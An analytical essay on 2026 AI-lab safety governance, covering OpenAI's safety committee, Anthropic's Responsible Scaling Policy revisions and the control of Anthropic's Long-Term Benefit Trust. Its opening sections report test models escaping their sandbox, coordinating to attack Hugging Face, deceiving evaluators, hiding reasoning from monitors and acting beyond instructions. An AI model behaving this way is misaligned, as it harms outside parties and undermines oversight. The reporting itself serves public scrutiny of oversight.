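### An incident with no release to halt

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been separate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

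OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

All of this happened before anyone had proposed releasing the models, so the SSC's clearest power did not apply. Its approval right may have applied, but the committee could have used it only if someone had told it what was happening. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but it has not said whether the committee knew of the earlier escapes.

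A company can bypass a safety referee without planning to. If the referee's main decision comes at release but the danger begins in testing, harm can occur before anyone has to consult the referee.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI became more cautious after the attack. In early August it announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in GPT-6 Astra, a model it was still developing, and that it would slow the work until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Later that month it disclosed a two-week pause in training (Fortune, 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, but also as less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and so harder to monitor.

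On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. Astra had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray's summary of her account in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), tests had found high levels of deception, and the model would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

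This is the strongest public example of internal safety checks stopping an OpenAI product. The company had finished the model and planned its launch, but cancelled the launch because of alignment tests.

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the company itself decided not to release the model, without a veto from the SSC. Jain, who works for OpenAI, explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributed it to the company. This matches OpenAI's written procedure, the *Preparedness Framework*, under which a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees the result. The committee may have been involved in private, and managers may have expected it to object, but neither OpenAI nor the press coverage credited it with the decision. The company also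 made its own decision to postpone an openly downloadable model in July 2025, according to *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025).

The distinction matters because managers who stop one launch can also decide to go ahead with the next. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's leaders were willing to give something up for safety in September 2026, but not what would have happened if they had wanted to launch and the committee had refused.

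The loss was probably moderate, too. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a recent model, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. A deceptive model that overstepped its instructions would also have been a poor product for businesses, and another incident so soon after Hugging Face could have been very expensive. Commercial interest therefore largely favored the safer choice. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted, that a competitor was about to match, and that only the committee thought too dangerous to release.

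## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a commitment its author can amend

OpenAI's managers decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing its test results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to make such decisions in advance. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework that listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It has since issued eight more versions, and in February 2026 it gave up the general promise to pause.

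### The 2023 design

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 required more protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run the model.

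According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

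In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and encourage competitors to adopt similar rules. It had also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments to act. In 2023, the company suspected that some later safeguards would be too hard for any one developer to implement, and it hoped governments would be helping by then. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

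The policy partly worked. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it activated the standard for its most capable models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. A company can evidently change its behaviour to comply with a rule it could have rewritten. But Anthropic reported that ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost, so this was a fairly easy test of whether it would comply.

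### Who can change the policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The board must consult the LTBT, the Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of its members, but doesn't need the trust's consent.

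Anthropic must publish a new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Even the weak rule protecting US inspectors general requires that Congress be notified 30 days before one is removed.

The chief executive and the officer both propose amendments to the policy and apply it. They make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer settles questions of interpretation. The policy gives outsiders no right to enforce it. If a rule blocks a launch, Anthropic can therefore change the rule without dismissing or overriding anyone. The main deterrent is how staff, customers and the public might react.

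The trust does have a veto in one situation. If a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead with a risky model is that competitors' models would create much the same danger anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk assessment. This puts a check where competitive pressure is likely to be strongest, though Anthropic judges how large a role the argument played.

### Nine versions in under three years

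Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still the current version in mid-November 2026. The table draws on its changelog. Classifying a revision as loosening or tightening the policy is partly a judgement, and several revisions did both.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | – | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed | After Anthropic had missed a testing deadline |
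| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Seven weeks before ASL-3 took effect |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider covered by ASL-3 security | Loosened | Eight days before ASL-3 took effect |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general promise to pause; new public risk reports and safety goals | Mostly loosened | Two weeks after Anthropic called an AI research threshold hard to rule out |
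| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold | Mostly clarified | Seven months before Anthropic said it had met the threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the trust over outside reviews | Tightened | No threshold was at issue |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see full reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed | One week before the date covered by its next risk report |

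When Anthropic published version 2.0, it admitted to four shortfalls under the first version, and its policy page still lists them (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy, and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

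Anthropic judged that the four shortfalls had not put anyone at much risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it remedied three of them partly by rewriting the policy. For instance, it doubled the testing interval, and it dropped the numerical safety margin because nobody could yet measure it with confidence.

Of the policy's revisions, the one in May 2025 came the shortest time before the rule it changed took effect. ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect its model weights against theft, with an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.2 to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.

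Anthropic described the change as minor. It argued that the danger at this level was large numbers of people getting biological or chemical weapons advice from an unguarded model. A trick that defeats the model's safeguards for everyone was more likely to cause this than theft of the model by one of the few employees capable of it. The reasoning is plausible, but it did not depend on events in May 2025, so Anthropic could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard.

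In 2026, Anthropic changed its definition of the AI research threshold twice. Version 3.0 set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress, which is harder because experiments also need computing power and other resources that faster researchers don't supply. Anthropic said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

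In version 3.4, Anthropic also excluded the case where AI tools double the rate of progress only by keeping it steady when it would otherwise have fallen by half. It did so because a steady trend gives little reason to expect the runaway acceleration that the threshold is supposed to catch. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Several revisions came shortly before the rule they changed would have applied. Anthropic may loosen rules when they are about to constrain it, or it may find a rule's faults only when it has to use the rule, as often happens with tax codes and building regulations. The dates fit both explanations. No revision made a threshold or required safeguard clearly stricter just before it applied, which counts against Anthropic. In its favour, the company still declared in November that it had met the AI research threshold, even though it had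 narrowed that threshold.

### The end of the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 lists Anthropic's own safety plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Many of the most demanding measures are among the industry recommendations, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

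Its reason is a collective action problem, in which each party has an incentive to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off. The public's safety depends on what all developers do. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. So a pause by Anthropic alone could leave the world less safe.

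Anthropic gave three more specific reasons for rewriting the policy when it did. First, test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

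The collective-action argument is strongest if competitors would continue whatever Anthropic did. But in 2023 Anthropic expected its example to influence them, and it did influence their safety frameworks. Any other leading developer could use the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment based on a forecast.

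Anthropic considered keeping the promise to pause but defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, which would have made the promise meaningless. It decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy, and removed the promise instead. This was the more open choice, because anyone could understand that the promise was gone, while few outsiders would have noticed a weak definition of ASL-4.

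### Commitments that depend on competitors

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic retains a promise to delay in two situations and adds a weaker promise for a third. "Highly capable" here means past the AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
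| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies if several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is also when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

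Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and the current text says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic was always free to pause, so this is a statement of intent.

### A broken promise or a living document

On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, critics published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

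The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the decision to drop the unilateral pause. The Swedish news article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and its chair, Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

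The argument for calling this a broken promise is that a commitment to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. If the company can withdraw the commitment as that moment approaches, it gave little assurance to the outsiders who relied on it. Anthropic may meanwhile have gained a reputation for caution that helped it with recruits, customers and officials.

Anthropic replies that "we have always intended for our RSP to be a living document". The record supports this limited claim. GovAI notes that the first version already committed the company to updating the policy regularly, and Anthropic published each change and followed its own amendment procedure.

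The reply works better for the thresholds and tests than for the pause. When Anthropic made the policy more flexible in October 2024, it said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It presented the details as open to change and the pause as the part that would stay. Readers therefore had good reason to take the pause more seriously than the rest of the text, even though the amendment clause allowed the board to remove it.

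### The AI research threshold in 2026

The policy's next serious test concerned AI that speeds up AI development. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

For the acceleration to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate. It compares progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and with the rate it would expect without such help. If hardware grows threefold and algorithms become three times better in a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend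 must seem likely to accelerate further.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's evidence on this question twice in 2026. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's first risk report, from February. It agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but evidence that appeared after the model's release persuaded it.

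Anthropic published its second risk report in August, covering its models as of 15 July. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The unredacted version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

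In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from one set of figures in the unredacted version that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. The evidence does not show that Anthropic misreported its status, though "less than 2" gave readers a misleading idea of how close it was to the threshold.

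On the same day, 5 November, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Over 11 weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

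Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that that figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, the policy's condition about automation was easily met, and the dispute was over whether the rate had doubled. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

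### What Anthropic did at the threshold

Anthropic announced the result in the documents for its share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold.

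Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The risk of lawsuits over misleading statements to investors may have encouraged candour at least as much as the policy did.

Relying on expectations was the more cautious choice, because evidence of faster progress appears only after the research is done, and a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders can do little to check the forecast. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

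Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy calls for several measures at that point:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- records of all critical development work, with AI searching them for threats from staff or from AI systems themselves
- systematic tests of whether Claude has dangerous goals
- an internal team that finds ways around Claude's safeguards better than the participants in its public reward programme do
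- risk reports on all of this, with outside review.

Anthropic had begun some of this well before November, launching the security projects by April. In October it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that an automated system had matched or outdone the public programme at finding weaknesses in its weapons classifiers, meeting that goal almost three months early. In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more.

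The promises that depend on competitors could in principle have required a delay, because they apply to models past this threshold. But Anthropic's determination was about the company's overall progress and did not place any current model past the threshold. The policy is unclear about what happens in that case. The same uncertainty affects its strictest rule on outside review, which also applies to models.

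The older policy would probably have demanded more. Since March 2025 it had included a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. The definitions differ, so the old threshold may not have applied in November 2026. Still, Anthropic removed the promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met the new threshold. It also had less reason to delay the announcement, because meeting the threshold no longer meant it might have to halt its work.

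Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then called on the industry to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with METR's findings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on "whether its developers are willing (or required) to hold it back". Anthropic's own policy required the company to do so until February 2026, but whether it does so now depends mostly on its willingness.

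### An outside reviewer with borrowed access

METR can check Anthropic's claims only if Anthropic lets it see the evidence. Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's review of another part of the August report, or redact any passage in it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving comments. Jurkovic and colleagues expected the terms of future reviews to be different.

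Anthropic redacted much more heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since competitors could use details of how to speed up AI research. But without that evidence, readers must largely trust METR's judgement.

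METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It used that freedom to report that the public version of the August report had understated the acceleration, which is some evidence that METR was not softening its findings in advance to avoid displeasing Anthropic. But METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation for its next review, and the company could refuse to cooperate without formally dismissing anyone.

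Since version 3.2, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers in the formal process, and the trust can demand a review that the policy would not otherwise require. The trust had not yet demanded one when Mowshowitz discussed the August report in his newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought it should do so next time.

### What the policy still requires

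Most of what remains firm in version 3.4 concerns publication, review and procedure.

| Subject | Status in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Risk reports | Anthropic must publish one every three to six months |
| Redactions | It must disclose each one and should briefly explain it |
| Access for staff | At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report |
| Outside review | Required if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the AI research threshold, or if the trust asks |
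| Compliance check | An outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe |
| Safety goals | Public targets, which Anthropic can change |
| Industry-wide recommendations | Not binding on Anthropic alone |
| Pausing if safeguards lag | Promised only in the two situations that depend on competitors |

Anthropic also promises to protect employees who report violations and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. These promises matter because staff may notice a problem long before an outside reviewer does.

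The duty to publish has already led Anthropic to disclose unwelcome news. In the August report, it revealed an 11-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A fixed schedule makes a failure to report easy to notice, as with the Pentagon inspector general's quarterly reports.

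Laws such as California's SB 53 now also require some publication, but Anthropic meets those requirements through a separate document, and the RSP remains voluntary. The board can therefore amend the procedural promises just as it amended the pause. Until July 2026, all staff with regular security clearance were entitled to read the unredacted risk reports. Version 3.4 reduced this guarantee to at least 200 people, because the company was growing and some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

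## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: who can end it

Anthropic's board can rewrite the company's safety policy, so it matters who picks the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees own no shares in the company. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. In 2026 the company amended its charter and then listed on the stock market with new classes of shares. These changes made it harder to work out who could assemble that majority.

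### One share, four directors

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law. It serves an aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the LTBT as Anthropic's main addition to the usual form of a public benefit corporation.

The trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opened its share sale in October, sets out five classes of stock.

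| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
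| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose them. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' control. The largest outside holders, Amazon and Google, have no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus for their stakes, which are 14.6% of the stock for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, both in Class N.

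The trust cannot forbid a launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, who supervise the managers who decide what to release. Even the board's authority over releases is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

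### The trustees

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and elect new trustees by majority vote. They must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, but management has no vote on the choice. The founders did help select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

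Two of the five original trustees soon left. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, resigned in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, left in April 2024 for a government post. The trust added no one until Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, joined in June 2025.

The trustees continued to change in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had become a trustee. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined in July, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October. When Anthropic went public, one seat was empty and the four trustees were Bernanke, Stubbs, Fontaine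 and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation.

Trustees hold no equity, so they do not gain directly from a rising share price, and Anthropic describes them as independent of management and investors. Cuéllar's move shows a gap in that protection, because a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did in about seven months as a trustee. Barring trustees from taking such a job for some years after they leave the trust would address this conflict of interest.

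### A majority that lasted about a month

The original plan gave the trust the power to elect a growing share of the board, reaching a majority by 2027 at the latest. The first director it elected, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joined in February 2026.

Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, says it gained its board majority on 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust had then appointed four of the seven directors. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October.

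That vacancy left the six remaining directors split evenly between those the trust had elected and those other shareholders had elected. Under the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding charter) then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore have won a vote with the support of two other directors, even if all three of the trust's directors had opposed him.

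For more than five months in the run-up to a major share sale, the trust had the right to a board majority but did not have one. The company did not need to override or remove anyone to gain this advantage, because filling the seat was the trustees' job. A slow search for a suitable director would have the same effect as deliberate obstruction. Directors don't have to vote in blocs, however, and no such split is publicly known.

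### The seat that employees can decide

The listing revealed a more formal limit on the trust. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust picks that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a TechCrunch article.

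On a board of seven, the designated director's seat can decide who has a majority. The founders' share elects three directors, and the trust elects another three without challenge. If the committee objected to the trust's choice for the seventh seat and employees sided with the committee, the trust would have only three directors, at least until it found a candidate whom the committee or the employees would accept.

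Employees might well side with the trust. Many people join Anthropic because of its concern with safety, and they could use their vote to defend a director whom managers disliked. However, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, when a planned share sale was at stake. The Class E shares that carry the Anthropic employees' vote have no financial value, but employees may also own other stock whose value depends on the decisions the director would review.

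In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust without the public shareholders' support. The designated seat is one way they could do so.

### Where the power to end the trust lies

Accounts of how to end the trust conflict, mostly because they describe different documents at different dates.

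| Date | Basis | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic's public description of the trust | Large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent |
| Before the 2026 amendments | An older certificate of incorporation | Two alternative routes, one of them needing 85% of the voting power in its later phase |
| September 2026 | The amended certificate | No stockholder override; converting the Class T share needs the trust's consent |
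| October 2026 | The registration statement for the share sale | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, in Mowshowitz's reading |

The Harvard forum article called the 2023 provision a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later revealed the percentages, using a copy of the document obtained from the State of Delaware.

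The familiar 85% threshold applied to only one of the routes in that older certificate. According to an automated fact-check in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the general route first required 75% of the voting power and later 85%. The other route required approval from the founders' voting stock along with other approvals, and in its later phase the founders' share was set at 75% of their stock. Longterm Wiki dates the increase in the general route to November 2024 in one entry and November 2025 in another, but on either date the higher figure applied by the end of 2025.

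In October 2026 loops examined the certificate as amended the month before and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. The certificate allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The writer inferred that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must lie in the trust agreement, the separate contract that governs the trust. That would reconcile Anthropic's 2023 statement with the certificate, but it would also mean that the most important rule about the trust's survival was not public.

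Amending the certificate is the harder way to weaken the trust. Delaware law requires the board to propose an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the trust is entitled to choose most of the board. The vacant seat therefore also matters here, because a board without a trust majority might propose an amendment that a full board would have refused. A provision in the trust agreement could remove the need for a board proposal.

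The share sale did not give the trust an end date. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, confirms that the Class T share does not expire. But the filing allows for the possibility that the stock "goes away", as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, puts it. The filing's stated reason is to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties.

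### Working out who has a veto

Suppose that ending the trust still takes 85% of the voting power and that the founders' 50.1% counts towards it. The founders could then block any attempt, because everyone else has at most 49.9%. They would have this veto under any threshold above 49.9%. The exact threshold would affect only how much support they would need from others to end the trust themselves.

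If the founders are in favour and the threshold is 85%, the remaining 34.9 percentage points must come from Class A, which holds 49.9. That is about 70% of the class's votes.

| How the founders' share votes | Class A support needed at 75% | Class A support needed at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| For ending the trust | 50% | 70% |
| Against | Impossible | Impossible |
| The founders cannot agree | 75% | 85% |

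The last row reflects a deadlock rule. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The veto therefore depends on a majority of the founders agreeing, which means four while all seven remain.

But it isn't clear that the founders' 50.1% counts. Their special share has that weight on "matters submitted to stockholders generally", and a vote on the trust might fall outside that category and be counted differently. The older certificate already left some shares out of the count, including Class T and non-voting preferred stock. The rewritten charter may not have kept the 85% threshold either.

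The founders would be hard to bypass even if their special share did not count. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own nearly 1.7 billion. Anthropic's charitable fund received 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion before the sale. If we add the new shares and exclude the third or so of the stock that Amazon, Google and the fund hold without votes, the founders have something like 14% of Class A. Blocking an 85% vote takes just over 15%, so they would need only a little support from other shareholders, or a few who did not vote.

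That smaller block will shrink if the founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, but it may shrink more slowly than they give. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The special share keeps its 50.1% however much stock the founders give away.

Mowshowitz's reading also implies that the trust can't be ended without the founders, since they would act together with employees. So the founders probably have a veto over ending the trust, although the simplest argument for it rests on an unconfirmed rule. A veto would protect the trust from investors who want faster profits, but not from the founders, who include the chief executive and president whose decisions the trust exists to check.

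Fried and Reiter's case for letting investors terminate such a body is also weaker if the founders can block the vote, because investors could then use that power only with the managers' permission.

The founders' special share disappears once its holding company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. After that, a coalition of outside shareholders could in principle reach an 85% threshold, if one applies. The trust would have more influence over the board but would lose its protection against investors. Anthropic's charter would then stagger the directors' terms over three years, making a sudden takeover of the board harder.

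### What the trustees are told

Under the September 2026 certificate, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. With advance warning, the trust could try to stop such a deal through its directors.

Both examples are transactions that would be hard to hide anyway. Safety disputes are more likely to concern what Anthropic trains, uses internally or sells access to. For these, the trustees depend on briefings, the directors they elected and the role the Responsible Scaling Policy gives them. The directors are reasonably well placed to help, since in October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both trust appointees. Still, trustees who meet a few times a year cannot ask about a problem if nobody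 has told them about it.

It is also unclear how freely the trust chooses its directors. The trust is party to a separate voting agreement, unpublished in October, that loops thought might require it to appoint directors in certain ways.

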